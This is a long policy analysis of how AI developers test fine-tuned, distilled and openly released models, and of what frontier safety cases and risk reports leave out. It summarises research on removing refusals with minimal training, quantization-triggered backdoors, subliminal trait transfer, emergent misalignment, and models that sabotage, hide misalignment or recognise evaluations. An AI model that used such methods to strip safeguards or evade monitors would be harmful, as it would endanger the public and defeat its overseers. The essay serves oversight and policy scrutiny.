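OpenAI promises its automated capability tests only for models that its framework covers, and the framework covers a distilled model only if its capability has jumped. This is sensible for most versions, because a company may make dozens a year that differ mainly in price, speed or tone, and a smaller copy of a harmless model is usually harmless too. But it means that someone has to notice a jump before the tests that would measure it become compulsory.

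Developers may also notice improvements through the ordinary benchmarks in coding, mathematics and science that they run on almost everything they sell. A large general improvement would probably appear there, but a narrow one might not. If OpenAI fine-tuned a small model on laboratory protocols for a drug company, the model might become twice as good at rescuing a failed virus culture while its coding score stayed the same or even fell. OpenAI might learn about the improvement from its customers' conversations, but only after release.

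A series of small updates could also cross a threshold without any single update looking significant. If the High threshold corresponded to 80 points on a biology test and the last model OpenAI formally assessed scored 70, four updates of three points each would bring the score to 82. On a strict reading of the footnote, OpenAI should compare the fourth update with the model it assessed, but nobody would know the score had risen 12 points unless someone ran the test again.

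A deadline avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on anyone's suspicion. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, called for a new comprehensive assessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a weaker rule. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its report on its most capable models, but it doesn't consider an update necessary if their capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model "similarly safe or safer". It says it "may" run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model. Unfortunately, these are optional, although they would help OpenAI decide whether the report needs updating.

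The footnote's exemption doesn't extend to models derived from Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI could still avoid a new assessment if an existing safeguards report addressed the risk. Relying on that report would be reasonable for filters that sit outside the model and work the same way for a smaller one, but much less so for evidence about how reliably Astra refuses, because a model distilled from Astra might refuse less often.

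### Steven Adler's criticism

OpenAI once promised more than this. In the 2023 version of its framework, it said it would test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", without any safeguards. In effect, its staff would train a copy of the model, as an attacker might, to be as good as possible at, say, breaking into computers, and then measure how good it had become. They would repeat the tests as often as necessary, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled.

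When version 2 appeared in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote. He also said he was happy overall to see an update, which had probably taken a lot of work and wasn't strictly required. Goldman and Kahn reported his criticism but quoted no reply from OpenAI.

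OpenAI's framework partly addresses fine-tuning. OpenAI says it will tailor its tests to the access it expects attackers to have, and gives "doing finetuning if the weights will be released" as an example. For a model that stays on its own servers, it tests a version that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and the best software available. The reasoning is presumably that outsiders can't retrain weights they don't have.

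Customers can retrain a model if OpenAI sells fine-tuning as a service, and thieves can retrain one they have stolen. The wording of OpenAI's framework could include the customers, because it gives releasing the weights only as an example. But launching a fine-tuning service changes the conditions of use only once, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to assess each customer's model separately afterwards.

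A version that never refuses is also a poor substitute for a fine-tuned one, because it shows what the model does without refusals, while fine-tuning can teach the model something new. Adler is therefore right that version 2 of the framework requires less. The weaker requirement matters most for a closed model just below the High threshold, which a little extra training might push over it.

### What fine-tuning does to safeguards

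Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model through further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing, then trained it on hacking competitions and, with access to web browsing, on tasks related to creating biological threats. The resulting models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High capability in both biology and cybersecurity. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss added at most a little biological capability. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

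This is about the best evidence a developer can offer before an open release, because it addresses what matters to an attacker. But it covers only one team's methods in 2025. Someone with better training data or newer tools could get more out of the same weights, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

Removing a model's refusals takes far less effort than that. In *GRP-Obliteration* (2026), Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft further trained 15 open models on a single prompt. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, then agreed to answer 93% of the requests in a benchmark covering 44 kinds of harmful request, up from 13%. This shows that nobody should count refusals as a safeguard once a model's weights are public. The experiment is weak evidence about whether the answers would have helped a criminal, because the training didn't make the model more knowledgeable.

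Fine-tuning can also damage a model's behaviour unintentionally. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave almost none. The researchers had selected questions that brought out the behaviour, so 20% isn't a rate to expect in ordinary use. The effect disappeared when they changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class. A business that fine-tuned a model on its own badly written code would have no reason to test the model's answers on unrelated subjects, so it could miss this kind of damage.

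### What distillation and compression can do

Fine-tuning can make a weak open model more dangerous even without dangerous training material. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues fine-tuned open models on a safeguarded frontier model's answers to permitted questions, then measured the open models' ability in hazardous chemistry. The training closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model, and answers from stronger frontier models produced larger gains.

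Neither developer could easily have caught this. The frontier model's safeguards worked as designed, because each question was one the model was meant to answer. The open model's developer may have tested its model carefully a year before the frontier model existed. A safety assessment of an open model can therefore go out of date because another company releases a stronger one.

OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation of their models, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). The companies have an obvious business interest in stopping it, but Kaunismaa and colleagues' results suggest that they also have a safety argument.

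Checking the training data doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a model can pass on traits through data that would look harmless to a reviewer. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They trained a second copy of the same underlying model on the numbers, and it chose owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misaligned behaviour was passed on in the same way, though the effect didn't carry over between models with different starting points.

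Quantization, a way of compressing a model, usually makes it only slightly worse. But Egashira, Staab and colleagues built models that behaved normally until someone quantized them with a popular method. They report in *Mind the Gap* (2025) that quantization raised the rate of insecure code by as much as 88.7 percentage points. They designed the models to do this, so a well-meaning developer is unlikely to produce one by accident. A company that downloads a stranger's model should still test the compressed file it intends to run.

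### Developers that release their weights

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework lists three claims that could show that malicious users won't cause severe harm with a model: they can't get dangerous help out of it, monitoring will catch them in time, or only trustworthy people have access. None of these claims holds after an open release, because anyone can download the model, train away its refusals and run it without monitoring. The developer can then argue only that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, even after fine-tuning.

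*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, argues that biological and cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes for models that people can use only through a company's servers. People will probably misuse such a model on a small scale first, and the company can then withdraw it. This may be too optimistic about biology, where the first serious misuse could be the catastrophe. In any case, the argument doesn't apply to openly released weights, because the company can't withdraw copies that thousands of people already have.

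Developers' frameworks vary in their commitments to test altered versions. METR found that seven of the twelve published policies included full "capability elicitation", which means trying to find the most a model can do. The seven were those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. NVIDIA, Cohere and xAI are not among them, though all three have released model weights.

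Microsoft's 2025 framework was among the clearest, because it included fine-tuning a model to improve the capability being tested and considering the resources a realistic attacker would have. Meta's 2025 framework called for a test version that accounted for the tools and surrounding software an attacker might use. That covers one row of the table at the start of this section, but it is weaker than a promise to fine-tune.

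Meta has since replaced that text with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. In April 2026, Meta said in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* that its standards apply to open, closed and API releases alike. (An API lets customers' software use a model that stays on the developer's servers.) Applying the same standard to every kind of release is fair only if open models have to meet it with their safeguards removed, since an attacker can remove them, while closed models can meet it with safeguards on.

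Meta couldn't rule out that a more recent model, Muse Wonder, had reached the company's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards. With safeguards, it rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). The rating with safeguards is the relevant one while Meta offers the model through its API and other products of its own, but the rating without them would apply if Meta released the weights.

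Meta promised in August to release the weights of its larger model, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks. A reader can judge such a release by checking whether the safety report includes results for a version that Meta's own staff fine-tuned to be dangerous. If the report has scores only for the published model, it leaves out the fine-tuned version that an attacker would switch to after about an hour.

At the end of 2025, Mistral and DeepSeek had no framework and had made no promise to test altered versions of their models. DeepSeek wrote in its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 that people could fine-tune a public model in ways that compromised its safety protections. It also reported safety tests of R1, but neither the warning nor the tests commit the company to anything for its next model.

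No company commits to doing much after it openly releases a model. OpenAI says it treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do, watches for new ways to draw more capability out of models, and reassesses its evaluations as needed. It could therefore discover that an open model it released a year ago can now reach the High threshold. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework doesn't say what OpenAI would do next. The company couldn't recall the model, but it could warn governments, ask sites like Hugging Face to remove the most dangerous derivatives, and hold back its next set of weights.

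There are also serious arguments for open release. Shah reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks it is safer for the public to have advanced AI than for a few large companies to control it. Independent researchers can also study an open model without anyone's permission, and most of the experiments in this section depended on that. These are good reasons to release many models, but they don't justify skipping the fine-tuning test, which costs little compared with training a model and is useful only before release.

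### The EU's rule for people who change a model

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission says that someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

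For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold is a third of that, or 10<sup>25</sup>. A fine-tune that takes 10<sup>22</sup> operations is a thousand times below it. If the modifier doesn't know how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a threshold of a third of 10<sup>25</sup> for a model with systemic risk. The same fine-tune is still more than 300 times below that threshold.

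Yet 10<sup>22</sup> operations is a lot of fine-tuning. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one), so 10<sup>22</sup> operations would be enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 billion tokens. Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 6,000 short examples, and Russinovich and colleagues used one prompt.

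The computation used to modify a model is also a poor guide to how much capability the change adds. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and tools. Most raised benchmark scores by as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training computation, far below the one-third threshold. The survey is old and compares benchmark scores, not dangerous abilities.

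The rule makes more sense as a way to divide up paperwork. Without a high threshold, a dentist's software supplier that fine-tuned a chatbot to book appointments might have to document it like a frontier developer. The Commission expects few modifications to cross the threshold for now. The criterion is only indicative, so a regulator could in principle decide that a small but dangerous modification counts as significant. That discretion might work against a careless company, but a criminal who removes a model's safeguards at home won't register as its provider. For most dangerous modifications, the original developer's pre-release tests are the only ones anyone will run.

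### What developers could still test

Developers say, correctly, that they can't foresee every change. Nobody in 2023 could have tested a model with the software of 2026, and no company could examine every derivative that other people upload. It would also be unreasonable to blame a developer for every crime committed with a model that somebody else deliberately altered.

Still, a developer can predict the general kind of most changes in the table, if not the details. Before an open release, it could choose a budget that an attacker might have, perhaps $100,000 and any public data, use it to make the model as dangerous as possible, and publish both the budget and the result. Wallace and colleagues have shown that a company can do this. If the fine-tuned model came close to a threshold, the developer could withhold the weights, assuming that attackers will improve.

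A company could run the automated tests on every smaller or updated version of its own models, instead of waiting for a reason to suspect a jump in capability. OpenAI already has "scalable" tests designed for frequent releases, so this should add little work. The company should test the exact files it intends to publish, including any compressed ones. Models that remain in wide use also need retesting every six months or so, using any tools that have appeared since the last test.

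A developer can also make some changes harder. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such material, over ten times more than earlier defences had withstood, and the researchers detected no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, where a search tool might put it. A developer that relied on filtered data would therefore have to test the model with a search engine attached before publishing its weights.

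## What safety cases for frontier AI leave out

A developer that has fine-tuned its own model to be as dangerous as possible still has to argue from the test result to a conclusion about safety. A safety case is that argument. Its claims become narrower at each step from the main claim down to the tests, and a harm left out at one step is also left out of every later step.

### Narrowing a claim until somebody can test it

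Britain's nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Reactor operators have to prove only that their particular reactor is safe, on its site and within specified limits. A frontier model has no site and no single use, so its developer has to choose an application and an environment before arguing that the model is safe.

Goemans and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, showed how a developer might make a safety case about hacking. They wrote an inability argument, which is an argument that a model is too weak to cause serious harm even if it attempts to. They start with a main claim about cyber risk and identify the risk models (their term for threat models) behind it. From these they derive proxy tasks, which stand in for parts of a real attack. Then they define the settings in which testers will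 run the tasks and connect the results to the claims.

The table follows those steps for an invented model. The hospital, the 40 tasks and the dates are made up.

| Claim after each step | What has dropped out |
|---|---|
| The model is safe | Nothing |
| Its hacking ability poses no unacceptable risk | Weapons, manipulation, suicide, and damage a model does through carelessness |
| A novice can't use it to shut down a small hospital's network | Professional criminals, states, the developer's own staff, agents that attack without being told to, and every other target |
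| It fails 40 tasks that represent the steps of such an attack | Steps with no task, such as staying hidden for a month |
| It fails them with these tools, in ten attempts each | Better tools, more attempts and fine-tuned copies |
| It failed them in March | Whatever people have learned to do with it since |

Each row is a sensible step from a claim nobody can test toward one that anyone with the right equipment can test. A good template would include several risk models, so a second branch might cover the professional criminals that this one drops. But each branch would narrow in the same way.

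The step from a real attack to a proxy task is probably the easiest to get wrong. A model's failure at the task is reassuring only if the task is no harder than the part of the attack it represents. If the model failed because the task used an obscure file format that a real hospital wouldn't have, the failure is not evidence that the model couldn't attack a hospital.

Testers who make only a few attempts may conclude that a model fails a task, even though an attacker who makes more attempts could get it to succeed. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, testers who try ten times have about a 60% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who tries a hundred times is more than 99% likely to succeed at least once.

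Still, the template makes these gaps much easier to find. Goemans and colleagues point out that developers already use risk models, proxy tasks and capability tests, but leave the argument connecting them implicit. Readers of an ordinary model card see a score and a verdict and have to guess why the score supports the verdict. A case written to this template states the argument, so readers can object to a specific step. The researchers offered the template as a proof of concept and accepted that the details were uncertain.

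### The sketches of 2024 and what replaced them

Two other papers from that year had a broader scope. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) sketched an inability argument for a widely deployed system, with a set of capability "red lines" and evidence that the system crosses none of them. They followed developers' frameworks and focused on catastrophic risks from certain dangerous capabilities, and they said they weren't claiming that such a case would be sufficient or sound.

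Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, considered more than the argument that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe. A developer could also argue that its controls would stop a capable model from causing one, or that the model is trustworthy enough not to try. The researchers described sixteen building-block arguments and rated each on how soon a developer could make it, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. None got the top rating on all three. Monitoring, externalised reasoning (making a model think in text that people can read) and testbeds did best. The researchers expected that strong arguments for much more powerful systems would need new research.

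The inability argument has held up worst over time. OpenAI can't use the cyber template for Astra, which it rates Critical in cybersecurity, because the template's main claim would be false. Anthropic has had to move from arguing that a model can't do something dangerous to arguing that it probably won't, and that someone would probably stop it if it tried.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its main claim was that there was a very low but not negligible risk of "autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". Anthropic extended this claim to future models that stayed within a specified scope. Anthropic then wrote a similar report for Opus 4.6, followed by company-wide Risk Reports in February and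 August 2026.

These arguments depend on more conditions than the old ones. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the claims in this literature, separating those that assert safety directly from those that hold only under specific constraints. An inability claim needs few constraints, since a model that can't write an exploit can't write one for any user, but a claim that monitoring will catch a misbehaving model is true only where the monitoring runs.

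### Anthropic's claims about misalignment

Anthropic's report of 14 August is the fullest published argument of this kind. Its 186 pages describe the situation up to 15 July and cover three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. None of them covers a criminal who deliberately uses Claude to break into a bank.

Anthropic divides the misalignment argument into eight main claims.

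| Claim, in slightly simpler words | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | 9 pages |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | 3 pages |
| 3. Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely | 12 pages |
| 4. Expected harm from severe misalignment that is unnoticed and appears only in some contexts is low | 2 pages |
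| 5. If known or context-dependent misalignment threatens a catastrophe, safeguards are likely to prevent it | 10 pages |
| 6. If unnoticed pervasive misalignment does, safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent it | Under a page |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | 2 pages |
| 8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Under a page |

Anthropic first argues that its model probably couldn't do much in secret. It then argues that the model's known faults are unlikely to do great harm, and that a hidden fault affecting everything the model does is very unlikely. If one of these judgements is wrong, monitoring and other safeguards may still prevent a catastrophe.

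If the hidden fault is pervasive, Anthropic is less confident in those safeguards and thinks they are only "somewhat likely" to work, so its argument relies mostly on the claim that no such fault exists. To use invented numbers, if there were a 2% chance of a pervasive fault that would lead to an attempted catastrophe, and a 60% chance of stopping the attempt, the remaining risk of catastrophe would be 0.8%. Better evidence that the fault doesn't exist and better safeguards would each reduce this risk, but neither could completely replace the other.

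Anthropic supports its conclusion that hidden pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four findings, each weaker than that conclusion. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each suggest "unlikely". Its experience with deliberately adversarial training and its examination of how it trained these particular models each suggest "somewhat unlikely".

Four modest pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. If each one independently cut the odds of a hidden fault by a factor of three, the combined reduction would be a factor of 81. But if all four depended on models behaving naturally under observation, and the models could tell they were being tested, the true factor might be closer to three. Anthropic lists this among the section's limitations, saying that models' awareness of evaluations may be more common than it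 believes. It also warns that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

Claude also reviewed the assessment, and Anthropic devotes about two pages to that review. A model's review is weak evidence about whether that model, or one with similar training, has a hidden fault, though a model can spot a gap in an argument as well as a person can, and perhaps better.

### The claim that the threat modelling is sufficient

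Most of the eight claims concern a danger that Anthropic has identified. The claim that its threat modelling is sufficient concerns the dangers Anthropic hasn't identified, or has considered and set aside. If those include an important route to catastrophe, the section's conclusion could be wrong even if all the other claims are correct.

No test can establish that a list of routes to harm is complete. A developer can make completeness more plausible by having separate teams draw up lists and comparing them, since a route that only one team thought of suggests that all the teams missed others. It can also check whether each past incident fits a route already on the list. Safeguards that work against many kinds of attack, such as restricting a model's internet access, also help because they may block routes that nobody has thought of.

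Even if this claim is true, it belongs to the misalignment section. It does not show that misalignment, automated research and two kinds of weapon are the only ways Anthropic's models could contribute to a catastrophe.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Safety cases should be updated when new evidence appears, but this update also means that, by Anthropic's own later judgement, the February estimate was too low for the level of risk six months later.

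### Unreleased models and matters outside the scope

The August report covers more about unreleased models than most safety cases would. It includes Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release and that Axios describes as apparently more powerful than the company's top Mythos model. Several of the subclaims about safeguards concern internal use, which Anthropic considers more likely than external use to lead to a catastrophe. A safety case limited to public products would have omitted internal use.

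The policy determines which other internal models a Risk Report must include, so Model 2 may not have been the only internal model. The report also excludes anything that happened after its cut-off date of 15 July.

Anthropic also spends about a page on considerations outside the scope of the misalignment section. Its earlier reports had limits on scope too. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic excluded threats in which people's intention to do harm plays a central part, as well as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and test-hardcoding, in which a model makes software pass its tests without solving the underlying problem. Anthropic limited the Opus 4.6 report to threats caused largely by the model's own actions.

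It is sensible to separate a model's own sabotage from human misuse because the evidence is different, and a single argument about both would be hard to check. To estimate misuse, a developer needs to know who might attack and what they lack, whereas estimating sabotage requires knowing what the model tends to do when nobody asks for harm.

Some cases involve both a person who intends harm and an AI that does more than it was asked. A disgruntled engineer might tell an agent to "cause trouble" for a former employer, and the agent might go much further than the engineer wanted. An analyst of sabotage could leave this case out because a person intended harm, and an analyst of misuse could leave it out because the person didn't ask for what happened. Someone has to check that whatever one section of the safety case leaves out appears in another.

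The August report's misalignment section does cover one human threat, in its claim about deliberately engineered misalignment. This presumably includes an insider or intruder tampering with a model's training. The pilot excluded intentional human harm, so the August report is broader in scope, though Anthropic spends less than a page on this threat.

Excluding sycophancy is harder to justify by the size of the harm. Leaving it out of a report on autonomous sabotage is reasonable, because flattery isn't sabotage. But families suing OpenAI allege that a chatbot agreed with suicidal users, and a developer could write an excellent sabotage report without mentioning that its model did this every day.

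### The contractors whose chats had no filter

The August report also gives a real example of a route that an earlier argument missed. Anthropic runs classifiers that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first deployed models with these classifiers in May 2025, but the classifiers didn't cover traffic from its contractors until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the report.

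Anthropic published its February Risk Report during those eleven months. An argument that the filters blocked dangerous requests could have been correct for every paying customer but wrong for the contractors. No capability test would have revealed this mistake, because the mistake was about where the filters were running, not about the model. To find it, someone had to list every way to access the model and check that the filter was running on each one.

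The Next Web reports that Anthropic afterwards downgraded its February verdict. The 133 million chats make it hard to describe the route as an obscure part of the system. They don't show how much harm the gap could have done, since nearly all of them may have been harmless and contractors are easier to identify than anonymous users.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi wrote that he had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because the company revealed alarming information it didn't have to disclose. He added that this holds only if the company isn't silently leaving out the worst. Outside reviewers are supposed to help check for that, but they are limited by the information they can access.

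### What METR objected to

METR has reviewed two sections of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published the first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. They describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who have only a report can judge whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, but they can't inspect the systems to see whether the evidence leaves something out. For example, someone reading a description of the bioweapon filters in February would have had no reason to ask about contractors.

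Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the October review, but it made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after hearing from the company, including some to their methodology, but say they didn't change any of their conclusions during the publication process.

Anthropic gave METR much better access for the second review, including a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data about how AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

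These two judgements are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. The objection matters because crossing a threshold triggers additional safeguards. If a company concludes too late that it has crossed one, those safeguards may also come too late, even though its estimate of the risk was right at the time.

METR had objected more directly to the February report, finding that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its own conclusion. For that assessment, METR had seen five passages missing from the public version and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. A safety case needs a sound argument even if its conclusion is correct, because a correct guess gives nobody a reason to trust the next one.

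thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up METR's response in a heading, saying that it questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low. I would expect many readers to remember only the second half.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI has so far applied the idea of safety cases to a much smaller part of a model's lifecycle. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

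The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. For that stage, OpenAI wants developers to fix training tasks that reward cheating, attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model, and keep transcripts that nobody can alter. The training run should pause automatically if a priority alert goes unanswered for too long.

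*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜淑情 on a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI's rules for approving a training run. A second staff member must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report that includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

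A dissenting report is a good way to find what a safety case leaves out without saying so, because its writer has no stake in the original list of threats. But the guidelines limit what the dissenter can usefully object to. For example, she might find that the finished model will have access to the company's payroll system once employees start using it. She would be right to worry, but the training team could correctly answer that its safety case covers only the training run.

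The same problem affects OpenAI's rule for pausing training. Under that rule, if somebody discovers something that could invalidate a safety case, such as a security flaw, the company should be ready to pause all affected training at once. A danger the case never covered can't invalidate it, so the narrower the case, the fewer discoveries will trigger a pause.

OpenAI had a good reason to start with training, where its safeguards had recently failed. The Hugging Face breach came from a model under test, and the September failure came from one in training. OpenAI resumed frontier reinforcement learning on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines. In *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, Singh attributes the restart to additional safeguards and doesn't mention a completed safety case, though his report is only a few lines long.

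OpenAI now requires safety reviews before internal and external deployment, but these reviews aren't necessarily safety cases. The company could close most of the gap by requiring the same written argument, dissenting report and vetoes at each of those later stages.

### How a sound argument can miss most of the risk

A safety case can contain no errors and still leave out most of the risk. For example, a developer might show, with excellent evidence, that the routes to catastrophe in its safety case carry a combined 0.1% chance each year, while one route it excluded carries a 1% chance. The total could then be as high as 1.1%, eleven times the figure in the safety case.

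More generally, if the covered routes carry a yearly risk *c* and the excluded ones a risk *e*, the total lies between the larger of the two and *c* + *e*. In this example, the total is 1.1% if the two catastrophes never happen in the same year and about 1.099% if they are independent, which makes no practical difference.

Over ten years at these rates, the risk from the covered routes grows to about 1%, while the total grows to about 10.5%. Further work on the covered routes would hardly help. Halving their risk would reduce the yearly total only from 1.1% to 1.05%, while halving the risk from the excluded route would reduce it to 0.6%.

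A developer may know of no route to harm that its safety case leaves out and still be unsure that its list is complete. If there is a 10% chance that it has missed one, and a missed route would carry a 2% yearly risk, the expected yearly risk rises by 0.2 percentage points, from a stated 0.1% to 0.3%. Two pages on whether the threat modelling is sufficient can therefore matter as much as twelve on hidden misalignment.

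A developer that wants to say "overall risk is low" has to give an upper limit for the risk from the routes it excluded. The 1% in this example is an invented figure for a route nobody has studied, and the real figure might be a thousandth of that, in which case leaving the route out would make no difference. But to claim a total below 0.2%, the developer would have to show that the excluded routes carry less than about 0.1%. If it can't, it can still truthfully say that the risk from the covered routes is low.

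When readers and journalists repeat a safety case's conclusion, they also need to include its limits. Axios reported that Anthropic considers the risks of the most serious harms from its models to be low. The argument behind that statement covers three threat models and has a cut-off date, which someone who sees only the headline would not know.

### Wider cases, and what they cost in rigour

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Ibrahim Habli and colleagues propose that a safety case should be balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case addresses safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity, and the trade-offs between them. An integrated case brings the social, ethical and technical arguments together so that people can trace them. A grounded case follows established safety practice, which includes paying attention to context and matching effort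 to the risk.

Habli and colleagues make a safety argument about the whole system in use, not just the model. For a hospital that uses a chatbot to advise patients, a broad safety case would have to address wrong advice, whether the chatbot works less well for people with poor English, who sees the records, and whether nurses have time to check its answers. A safety case about biological weapons would leave out most of this.

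A wide safety case can also show when a safeguard against one harm causes another. Stricter refusals might make a model less useful to a poisoner but also stop it from telling a parent what to do about an overdose. A developer making a narrow case about poisons would count both refusals as successes.

Some rigour is lost, though. Two competent reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether a system's benefits and burdens are fairly shared, because that depends partly on what people think is fair. A narrow claim about hacking tasks, by contrast, can fail in a way that everyone recognises. Strong evidence for one part of a safety case might also make readers too confident about another part, where the developer has only a survey and some interviews.

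A wider case also depends on more claims, any of which could be false. If a case needs five claims to be true and each independently has a 98% chance, all five hold about 90% of the time. With twenty such claims, the figure falls to about 67%. It falls because the longer case includes doubts that the shorter one left out, not because the system is more dangerous, but a company that publishes the longer case may still look worse.

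The hospital can describe its patients and staff, but the model's developer has thousands of business customers and can't write a whole-system case for each. The developer could supply the part about the model and state the conditions under which its evidence holds, such as which filters must be running. The hospital would then have to show that it meets those conditions and argue the rest itself. This would work for organisations with safety staff, but much less well for a small company that quickly connects the model to its email.

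For a general-purpose model, it is probably better to keep the narrow arguments and add rough ones for the risks they exclude. Anthropic's report already has a page on considerations outside the scope of its misalignment section. Anthropic could extend it by naming each excluded route to harm and giving a range for its risk, even one as wide as 0.01% to 1%. Such a range would be poor evidence by nuclear industry standards, but it would let readers see whether the excluded routes might carry more risk than those that take up most of the report.

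## Whether another policy or a law covers the excluded risk

Developers rarely say that an excluded risk needs no attention. Anthropic leaves such risks to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and OpenAI leaves persuasion to its Model Spec and its rules for customers. Each company also has a document written for regulators, and several laws now apply to both companies. With so many policies and laws, readers can easily assume that one of them covers an excluded risk.

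Five questions help to check whether it does:

1. Which document covers the risk? The company should name a text that anyone can look up.
2. Who is responsible for acting on it?
3. What triggers action? It could be a test score, a complaint or a death, as long as the company says which.
4. Can it stop a release, or stop staff from using the model?
5. Does anyone publish evidence of how well it works?

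The fourth question is the hardest to pass, but a policy that fails it can still do a lot of good. For example, a bank's fraud team can't close the bank, but customers would lose far more money without the team.

### Usage policies

In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said its platform safety teams write its usage policies, monitor how people use the models, act against violators, and pass what they learn to the teams that work on safety earlier in development. That answers the first two questions well. The trigger is also clear, because the company acts when it finds a violation.

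This works against a fraud gang, whose accounts the company can close, but it works badly for a suicidal teenager, because she is the person at risk and closing her account may not help her. The policy can even protect the company. When Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, part of its defence was that Adam had misused ChatGPT.

A policy for customers also doesn't cover what the developer's own researchers do. If the developer publishes a model's weights, it can't stop someone from misusing them by closing their account, though it can still put conditions in the licence.

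Usage policies have some role before release. Anthropic reports that it tests models with outside experts on topics its Usage Policy covers, and that its red teams look for misuse such as fraud and incitement to violence. But in describing this testing, Anthropic doesn't specify a result that would delay a launch.

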